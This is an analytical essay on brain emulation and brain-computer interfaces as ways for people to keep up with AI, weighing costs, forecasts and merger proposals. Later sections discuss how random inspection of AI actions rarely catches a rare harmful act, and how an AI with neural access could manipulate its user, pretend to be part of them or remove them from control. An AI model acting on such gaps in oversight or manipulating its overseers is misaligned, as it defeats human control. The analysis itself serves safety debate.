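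The largest human brain map at this resolution also covers about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain. When the 2025 report appeared, researchers had fully proofread 104 of the map's roughly 16,000 neurons. In a newer project, Stanford researchers plan to spend five years collecting data to train a "digital twin" of the human brain, though The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether it is feasible or useful.

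### The size and cost of a human map

A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's (86 billion versus 140,000). The human neocortex alone has over 3 million times as many synapses as the fly's whole brain. If proofreading took as long per neuron as it did for the fly, a human brain would take about 20 million person-years.

The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen quickly, from about $16,500 for the worm to around $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, a summary of the report, projects about $1 by 2030. The table applies the $100 and $1 figures to larger brains.

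| Animal | Neurons | Cost at $100 a neuron | Cost at $1 a neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | $14 million | $140,000 |
| Mouse | 70 million | $7 billion | $70 million |
| Human | 86 billion | $8.6 trillion | $86 billion |

Even the figures in the last column may be too low for mammals, whose neurons are larger and have more synapses to trace. Imaging is another obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that 20 of the fastest electron microscopes would need about four years to scan a mouse brain. A human brain has 2,400 times the volume, so scanning one in the same time would take 48,000 microscopes. The images would fill more than 2 zettabytes (2 × 10^21 bytes) before compression.

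Newer methods might avoid much of this work. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading. The essay's author now thinks $100 million and five years would be enough. One reason is that a swelling gel can enlarge brain tissue about twentyfold, making the connections visible under cheaper light microscopes. Another is that protein labels can give each neuron its own colour, so software can recognise a fibre again after losing track of it.

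The third reason is an AI tool from Google that proofreads about 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. At that rate, one copy would take over 7 million hours to proofread a mouse brain, and 170 copies running continuously would take five years. The plan seems possible, but nobody has yet combined these methods on a whole mouse brain.

The same author expects a human emulation "likely in the next few decades". Eon's goal of emulating a mouse within two years looks much less realistic, since even this optimistic plan allows five years just for the map. Carl Shulman expects advanced AI to arrive first and then build any emulations.

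### How much detail an emulation needs

All these estimates assume that a wiring map, perhaps with some chemical labels, contains enough information for emulation, which neuroscientists dispute. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* describes a 2012 debate in which Sebastian Seung argued against J. Anthony Movshon that connectomes could reveal the brain's computations. Shiu's results support Seung's view for simple behaviour, but the worm's unexpected signal paths are evidence against it.

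Tsvi Benson-Tilsen says scientists understand fairly well what happens in a neuron within a second but know little about processes that take more than five seconds, which he thinks are essential to thinking. If he is right, an emulation could react normally to a pinprick but be unable to work through a problem. Without the right rules for changing its synapses, it also couldn't form lasting memories.

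A model could match all of a brain's recorded activity and still fail in a new situation, because different combinations of cell and synapse properties can produce the same activity. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore recommend starting with worms, fish and flies, where researchers can record activity, map the wiring and measure the chemistry in the same animal. Researchers could then remove details from a model one at a time to see which are necessary. Starting with these animals is sensible, but studying flies can't show whether human reasoning depends on something that flies lack.

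### What emulation would change about a mind

A successful emulation would remove several limits. Its operators could run it faster than a living brain, save a backup, or start a thousand copies of one expert. It could work 168 hours a week instead of 40. A faithful copy would presumably still get tired. Operators could restart it from a rested state, but it would lose whatever it had learned since then. Copies of the same emulation would also start with matching synapses, so for a while they might be able to pool what they learned, as copies of an AI model do.

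The operators could also inspect any neuron and edit the structure, testing each change on a copy first. Unlike evolution, they would not need every intermediate design to survive. But Benson-Tilsen points out that they would still have to work out for themselves what makes a brain smarter, whereas a genetic score at least takes advantage of natural differences between people.

Until someone made such changes, an emulation would think the way its original did. If it ran 1,000 times faster than a person, it would multiply two ten-digit numbers in about 0.6 seconds instead of ten minutes, but an ordinary processor would still be hundreds of millions of times faster. The emulation would also keep the person's habits, prejudices and mistaken beliefs. A thousand copies of an engineer who misremembered a formula would all make the same error, so a vote among them wouldn't catch it.

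Scanning destroys the brain, so emulation would replace a person rather than enhance them unless a copy with their memories is the same person. Philosophers disagree about whether it is.

### Why an AI built from scratch could be cheaper

An emulation has to reproduce the brain's methods even where a computer has better ones. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a simplified mouse brain takes about 10^14 operations a second and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. Scaling that up by neuron count to a human brain gives about 10^17 operations a second, at the top of Carlsmith's main range, and 1,200 to 2,500 terabytes. The leading chip they describe holds 288 gigabytes, so the simulation would need roughly 4,000 to 9,000 of them. At up to about 1,400 watts each, the chips would use roughly 6 to 12 megawatts. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost $600 to $1,200 an hour,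 more than most employers would pay for one ordinary worker running at normal speed.

Those chips would have processing power to spare and might run the emulation faster if they could exchange signals quickly enough. At 1,000 times normal speed, they would have to simulate each millisecond of brain activity in a microsecond, including the time to send messages between thousands of chips. Ordinary AI models avoid much of this difficulty because engineers design them around the hardware. GPT-3 needs about 3.5 × 10^11 operations to produce a token, which is a word or part of one. An emulation talking at 150 words a minute would use more than 100,000 times as many for each word. The comparison shows how much computation an AI system can avoid by leaving out everything a brain does besides choosing words, although GPT-3 is far less capable than a person.

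Partial success might widen this advantage. If researchers discovered how the cortex learns from so few examples, AI developers could use the method without copying anyone's 10^14 synapses. Benson-Tilsen considers this a serious danger because the resulting system wouldn't be limited by the size of a skull. He also worries that an incomplete emulation could have distorted values. The deeper brain structures most involved in values are more varied than the cortex and harder to model, so builders might fill the gaps with whatever seemed to work.

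How likely a brain-inspired AI is to arrive before an emulation depends on what brain maps show. Those published so far show connections at one moment and reveal little about how learning changes those connections, which AI developers would most want to know. But a general learning rule would probably be much easier to find than all the details of one person's brain, and researchers would need the rule anyway to make an emulation that could learn.

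## Arguments and forecasts about keeping up with AI

AI systems keep improving during the time it takes to develop, approve and carry out any kind of human enhancement. Some technologists think people can keep up by merging with AI. Their critics think people could keep up only briefly, though several of these critics still want enhancement for other reasons.

### Musk's case for a faster connection

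Elon Musk has argued for years that people will fall behind AI because their output is slow. At a summit in Dubai in 2017, as Jin recounts, he said a fast link to the brain could help people and machines form a symbiosis, and might solve the problems of controlling AI and staying useful beside it. In June 2025 he was still promising a huge increase in speed. Tesla North's *Neuralink Summer 2025 Update* (2025) reports that he compared Neuralink's hardware to the broadband connections that replaced dial-up modems.

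Musk explained his reasoning more fully in a 2024 interview on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*. He said that to share an idea, a speaker has to guess what the listener knows, compress the idea into a few syllables, and hope the listener can reconstruct something similar. A direct link might carry more of the original idea. Musk said people communicate less than one bit a second averaged over a day, while AI systems could exchange a trillion bits a second. He said even a friendly AI system would find dealing with people "like talking to a tree".

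Musk also suggests that people could stay in charge of a far more capable AI by acting as its source of will. He describes the cortex as much more intelligent than the limbic system, a set of older brain structures involved in drives and emotions, yet says the cortex spends most of its effort satisfying the limbic system. In his view, phones and computers already form a third layer that serves the other two, and an AI layer might do the same.

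This picture is attractive because it doesn't require people to match AI's ability, but it does depend on the AI sharing its user's aims. The limbic system and the cortex evolved together in bodies that survive or die as a whole, so natural selection favored cooperation between them. Nothing comparable ties an AI system's aims to those of its user. Someone would have to build that tie, and a faster connection doesn't provide a way to do it.

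Musk's figure for daily communication is about right, but it undermines his argument. People speak roughly 16,000 words a day, which at five bits a word is 80,000 bits, or an average of 0.9 bits a second over 24 hours. But at 150 words a minute, saying those words takes less than two hours. People aren't speaking for most of the day, so the speed of speech can't explain the low daily average.

Musk also suggested that implants might reach a megabit (a million bits) a second in about five years. At five bits a word, that is 200,000 words, or two novels, every second. People can't compose text that fast, so most of this traffic would have to be something other than deliberate messages. Musk conceded that compression may be healthy because it forces people to decide what matters, and he expects a faster link to make them more verbose.

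### McConaghy's growing co-processor

Trent McConaghy, an entrepreneur who has worked on AI for chip design, has a more detailed plan for merging. He described it in early 2024 on The Jim Rutt Show, in the episode *Trent McConaghy on AI & Brain-Computer Interface Accelerationism (bci/acc)*. He expected superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in most fields, within three to ten years. He argued that slowing AI down would fail because a single country or company that refused to stop could dominate the rest. He concluded that people should get access to the same silicon hardware that AI uses.

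In McConaghy's plan, a person starts with an electronic co-processor that has perhaps a tenth of the brain's computing power. The brain trains it through constant feedback, much as AI companies train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. As the connection gets faster, the co-processor grows to match the brain, then to exceed it tenfold, and eventually a thousandfold, when the brain supplies only 0.1% of the combined computing power. McConaghy thinks the person could carry on in the silicon part after the body dies.

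Starting with a weak co-processor is a sensible precaution, since people could notice its mistakes before it became powerful. But as it grew, most of what it learned would have to come from sources other than a person's deliberate feedback. At ten bits a second for 16 waking hours, a person could give it less than 600,000 bits of feedback a day, while a network the size of GPT-3 has 175 billion weights to adjust.

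Brain recordings could provide much more training data than deliberate feedback. *Be the AGI you want to see in the world*, which describes its proposal as highly speculative, suggests connecting electrodes to an artificial network and training it to predict and write neural activity. However, a network can predict a neuron's next spike without sharing the person's aims.

Jim Rutt, the show's host, raised two other objections. He said that AI systems that don't have to work through a brain could advance faster than those that do. McConaghy replied that people control nearly all the money and hardware today, which gives hybrids a head start. Rutt also said that an AI system that could stimulate neurons could influence a person directly, without needing to persuade them. McConaghy answered that a co-processor that has become part of you can't meaningfully hack you, though he conceded that it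 might only pretend to be part of you.

The head start is real, but those who have it don't have to use it for hybrids. A company will put its chips wherever they earn the most, including in unconnected AI systems if those do better work. McConaghy's reply therefore works only if hybrids are already competitive or laws favour them.

His own career provides better evidence for a partnership. When his first company's software designed analog circuits, engineers rejected many of the results because they knew the circuits would fail for reasons the simulator left out. The company did better after it gave the engineers more control. They had information that the machine lacked, as people did in chess before programs learned to evaluate positions. But the engineers used ordinary screens and keyboards, so their experience supports teamwork rather than implants.

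McConaghy also wants to start with devices outside the skull, such as glasses for sending silent messages, to win public acceptance before asking anyone to have surgery. He cites Stephen Hawking as someone who typed through sensors on his scalp, but Hawking controlled his computer by moving his cheek. Typing with brain signals recorded through the skull is still very slow.

### What screens and keyboards already do

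Bostrom had answered much of this in the second chapter of *Superintelligence* in 2014. Implants can cause infection and bleeding, and a healthy person can get most of their benefits from devices outside the body. The eye already sends the brain far more data than people act on, and the visual cortex is very good at interpreting it. Bostrom asked why someone whose brain could learn to read a new stream of data from an implant wouldn't view the same data on a screen instead.

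Sending thoughts from one brain to another is no easier. Each brain represents ideas in its own way, so a device would have to translate between them, as words already do.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make a similar argument in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that screens can already deliver information from the internet to the brain. An implant would be better than a screen only if it could install knowledge directly, which nobody knows how to do. Keyboards, mice and steering wheels are also hard to improve on.

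The screen argument is convincing for input but weaker for output, because people have no equivalent of the eye for sending pictures. McConaghy imagines someone visualising a rough image, an AI system producing a finished version, and the two refining it within seconds. This could greatly help an architect who would otherwise spend an hour drawing, but deciding what the building should be like would still be slow.

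Yudkowsky and Soares also compare enhanced people to cyborg horses. With enough technology, someone could build one that keeps pace with a racing car. But an engineer who started in 1908, the year Ford introduced the Model T, would still have been working on it when cars were everywhere, because a fast car is much easier to build. They think AI has the same advantage over enhanced brains. Even if people could control ten computers at once with their minds, an AI system could control a million and work ten thousand times faster.

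Horses, however, had no say in whether anyone built cars, whereas people can regulate AI, refuse to buy it or keep certain decisions for themselves. The analogy is good evidence that people couldn't match AI's performance in open competition, but little evidence that they have to allow such competition. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that people have a choice, since they want governments to halt the development of more powerful AI.

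### The slower-partner ceiling

Even a very good partnership is limited by its slower member. Suppose a job takes 100 hours, of which a person works 10 and a machine 90. If the machine becomes instant, the job still takes 10 hours, so the team is at most ten times faster. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the point in 1967 about programs that could run only partly in parallel. If *h* is the person's share of the original time, and the person and machine become *s* and *m* times faster, then

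$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{\dfrac{h}{s}+\dfrac{1-h}{m}}$$

The table sets *h* at 10% and compares an ordinary person with one who works twice as fast. In the last column, the machine also does the person's share.

| Machine's speed | With an ordinary person | With a person twice as fast | Machine alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 1.05 | 1 |
| 10 times | 5.3 | 7.1 | 10 |
| 100 times | 9.2 | 17 | 100 |
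| 1,000 times | 9.9 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Instant | 10 | 20 | No limit |

On these figures, faster people become more valuable to the team as AI improves, provided the team still needs them. Doubling the person's speed saves only 5% of the time when the machine is slow, but half of it when the machine is instant. Supporters of enhancement could make more of this argument.

But a manager can raise the limit more easily by delegating routine approvals to the machine. Cutting the person's share of the work from 10 hours to one raises the limit from 10 to 100. Enhancement would have to make the person ten times faster to achieve the same result. Competition would therefore push companies towards delegation long before it pushed them towards enhancement.

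A machine working alone is also limited by steps it can't speed up. If five of the original 100 hours go to growing cells in a laboratory, and the machine does its own share instantly, the work takes 15 hours with a person and five without. Removing the person then makes the work three times faster, rather than infinitely faster. In fields that depend on slow experiments, factories or courts, people could stay involved for a long time without slowing the work much.

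Adding people can also increase the number of jobs completed, since ten reviewers can handle ten projects at once, but each project still takes just as long. A pharmaceutical company could accept that wait, while a network under attack from fast-moving software might fail before people could respond.

### When a person is worth the delay

Waiting for a human review is worthwhile on average when the loss it could prevent, multiplied by the chance of preventing it, exceeds the cost of the delay. For example, a review that costs $1,000 and has a one-in-10,000 chance of preventing a $100 million accident prevents $10,000 in losses on average. The case for review is weaker if an automated check could catch the same error, or if reviewers see so few problems that they stop paying attention.

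Consent is different because a machine can't give it for someone. An AI system may accurately predict which operation a patient would choose, but the patient still has the right to choose. The same is true of voters and people signing contracts. Making these decisions faster has limited value, and rushing them can defeat their purpose.

Oversight doesn't always require a person to check everything. Suppose an AI system takes a million actions a day and an inspector examines 200 at random. The inspector has an 87% chance of finding at least one harmful action if 1% of the actions are harmful, but only a 0.02% chance if just one in the million is. An enhanced inspector who checks twice as many would raise these chances to 98% and 0.04%. Faster inspection therefore barely helps to catch a rare, serious act, and an organisation would do better to work out which actions to inspect.

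### How fast AI and enhancement are improving

METR, a research group that tests AI systems, has produced one of the best-known measures of AI's progress. It finds out how long skilled people take to complete various tasks, mostly in software, and which tasks each model completes. It then fits a curve of roughly the form

$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/H)^{\beta}}$$

Here *P* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, though the model may take only minutes. β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. *H* is the model's time horizon, the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing.

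OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). That is nearly eight doublings in 35 months, or one every 4.5 months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) found a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's stricter horizon, which requires an 80% success rate.

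If the horizon doubled every four months from 12 hours in February 2026, it would reach a month of full-time work (about 167 hours) in about May 2027. If it doubled every seven months, as METR earlier estimated it did from 2019 to 2025, it would reach that length in about May 2028.

This projection warrants caution. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that its present tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and the newest models are beyond that range. A correction in March 2026 had already lowered some recent values by up to 20%. Succeeding half the time isn't good enough for most jobs, and software tasks with clear answers are easier to automate than work that depends on colleagues, clients and unstated goals.

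Some forecasters expect much slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) asked when AI would outperform a top-10% professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050, and the median forecaster with an excellent record said 2047. But the institute has said that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The philosopher Toby Ord expects progress to slow noticeably from 2027.

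Musk's forecasts are among the earliest. In Singju Post's *Tesla CEO Elon Musk on All-In Podcast* (2025), he said AI might surpass any single person at anything in 2026 and everyone together by around 2030. By July 2026, according to CEOInterviews' *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he expected AI to surpass everyone together in about five years.

Implants have improved much more slowly than AI time horizons. Neuralink reported about 8 bits a second for cursor control in 2024 and now gives its record as 11.32, which means the speed is doubling roughly every four years. It would now have to double every two months to reach Musk's megabit a second by August 2029. In the same 2024 interview, Musk also predicted that an implant user would beat a professional video game player within a year or two (Fortune, 2024). Neuralink now claims that an implant user can beat most mouse users at moving a cursor, which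 is a much lower standard.

Production of implants could grow faster than their performance. In a December 2025 post that Jin quotes, Musk said Neuralink would begin high-volume production and almost fully automated surgery in 2026. But Musk said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that implants for healthy people should wait until thousands of patients have used them for years at minimal risk. If Neuralink reached its thousandth patient in 2028 and waited three more years, healthy people would start getting implants in 2031, about when Musk expects AI to surpass all of humanity. After eight years of reporting on Neuralink, the journalist Ashlee Vance declines in *The Merge* to predict how fast implants or AI will advance.

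Genetic enhancement would come too late to help people keep up with AI even if the median expert's forecast is right, because children selected as embryos today would only be in their early twenties in 2050.

### How long an advantage would last

If an enhancement makes a person *g* times better on some measure, and AI's performance on that measure doubles every τ months, the advantage lasts

$$T=\tau\log_2 g$$

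months. With a four-month doubling time, a twofold gain lasts four months and a tenfold gain lasts about 13. If AI's doubling time were five years, the twofold gain would last five years. Time horizons don't measure human and machine ability in general, so these are illustrations, but they show why slowing AI can do more for an enhanced person than a larger enhancement.

niplav, in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, makes this argument about supervision. If an implant makes someone twice as good at supervising an AI system, the advantage disappears once the system becomes twice as capable. And when AI has passed human ability at most parts of a task, the person becomes the part that holds the pair back.

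Carl Shulman reached a similar conclusion in a comment on *We have to Upgrade*, a 2023 forum post. He thought the available enhancements would let people keep up with general AI for a few weeks or months at most. AI research would keep improving the machine part of each human-machine combination while the brain stayed much the same, until the combination was effectively an AI system.

Shulman's reasoning about performance is persuasive, and a four-month doubling time is consistent with his estimate of "weeks or months". But people could stay useful for longer, because a person can contribute private information or legal authority even after AI surpasses them at every skill. His estimate also assumes that AI progress becomes very fast. If a shortage of chips or electricity stalled progress, a good enhancement might help for years.

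*BCIs and the ecosystem of modular minds* predicts that in the long run people won't be able to compete with populations of AI agents, because humans use more energy and take much longer to produce a new generation. The claim about energy is doubtful for now, since a person's body runs on about 100 watts and a leading AI chip can use several times that. The point about generations is much stronger, because a company can copy a trained model in minutes, while a person takes about 20 years to raise and educate.

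### Whether a closer link would improve control

Control depends less on speed than on whether an AI system accepts correction. niplav collected several ways implants might help with alignment, the task of giving AI systems the aims their developers intend. A supervisor with a better working memory might understand a system's plans more fully. Someone who could follow its reasoning in real time might spot attempted deception. Developers could use a person's reactions as a training signal, or have a person do the long-term planning and leave only short tasks to the machine.

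A person at a keyboard can do most of these things, only more slowly, so niplav concludes that interfaces speed up supervision but don't provide a new kind. He or she also could find no clear written account of what merging with AI would involve. Collecting the arguments made niplav more optimistic about research on interfaces, by a factor of perhaps 1.5, but still less optimistic than about research on how AI systems work internally.

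An interface could also make matters worse, because an AI system with access to someone's neurons might manipulate that person more easily than with words. If its aims conflicted with the person's, it would have reason to remove the person from the process. niplav assumes that AI systems single-mindedly pursue a goal, and a system without that trait would be less dangerous. A device that only reads the brain would remove the risk of direct stimulation, though the system could still mislead its user through a screen.

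Shulman sees little use for implants in alignment, because people shouldn't give an AI system they distrust access to their brains, and a trustworthy one could understand them well enough through speech. For systems that people partly trust, an implant could transmit a supervisor's doubts a moment sooner than a stop button would.

He does suggest that if interfaces could reveal whether someone was lying, American and Chinese leaders might use them to prove that they intended to keep an agreement on AI. Present implants decode attempts to move and speak, which is far from reading a leader's intentions. Each government would also have to trust the device, so inspecting data centres seems easier.

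In 2017 Musk thought implants might keep people in control of AI, but he now sounds pessimistic. According to CEOInterviews' summary of his July 2026 interview with *The Economist*, he said people would no longer be in control in ten years. Antena 3's *Elon Musk spune că „umanitatea nu va mai putea controla inteligența artificială”* reports that he later told employees of Cursor, a software company he had recently bought, that his own AI company should build technology to control AI automatically before its rivals did.

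### Enhancement during a slowdown

Better decisions are a more realistic goal for enhancement than keeping up with AI permanently. Shulman thinks enhancement could help most by improving early choices, such as how to align the first very capable systems. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise told readers of *If Anyone Builds It* that smarter people might find a way out of the danger, even though such people could never compete with a superintelligence.

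*We have to Upgrade* estimated that people would lose control of AI in about six years, but that a substantial upgrade to the human mind would take about 15. A commenter who had left a neuroscience doctorate to work on AI safety thought AI would have to be delayed by about 20 years, and that extra effort would lengthen the delay more easily than it would shorten the research. Another commenter thought an upgrade within 15 years was extremely unlikely, because testing alone could take that long even if a prototype already worked in chimpanzees.

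A slowdown also helps people without enhancement. Suppose 1,000 researchers have one year to make AI safe. Making each of them 10% more productive adds 100 researcher-years of work, while delaying AI by a year adds 1,000. The delay helps more unless the problem requires ideas that no ordinary researcher could have, which is why Benson-Tilsen wants people far more intelligent than anyone alive.

Decision-makers may not lack intelligence, either. niplav observes that the people developing dangerous AI are already very intelligent, and that implants would help them as much as they would help safety researchers. Implants could then have almost no effect on the danger. A government could try to give safety researchers earlier access, but it would have to keep a valuable technology away from some of the world's richest companies.

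### Enhancements that AI develops

AI might develop the enhancements itself. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* (2026) forecasts that brain interfaces will become one of AI's most transformative uses within a decade, mainly by restoring speech and movement and treating illness. Shulman expects advanced AI to build the first brain emulations, which he considers far more powerful than an implant.

Here too, the slower part of the work limits the overall speed-up. If a 15-year programme consists of five years of design and ten of trials in patients, instant design would make it only 1.5 times faster. AI can't make a child grow up sooner or show in a week how an implant affects the brain over a decade. Emulation could avoid much of this delay if testing changes on software copies proved possible and ethical.

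The order of events matters more than the speed. If people need advanced AI to invent the enhancement, they have to rely on that AI before the enhancement can help them supervise it, so enhancement couldn't be how they first make AI safe. It might later let them understand more of what AI does, or take part in work that would otherwise be beyond them.

### Access and dependence

McConaghy said on The Jim Rutt Show that at least millions of people, and preferably billions, would need access to a successful interface for humanity as a whole to compete. If only a few thousand could afford one, everyone else would face enhanced people as well as AI.

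Users would also depend on the manufacturer. Companies have already stopped supporting eye implants that people still had, and someone who did much of their thinking on a company's co-processor would have far more to lose. The company could raise its prices, change the software or go bankrupt. McConaghy worries most about privacy, because governments, criminals or the manufacturer might read recorded thoughts. He suggests that only the user should hold the encryption keys to their data. This could protect stored recordings, but the decoder has to read the signals before it can act on them, so the user would still have to trust whoever wrote the decoder.
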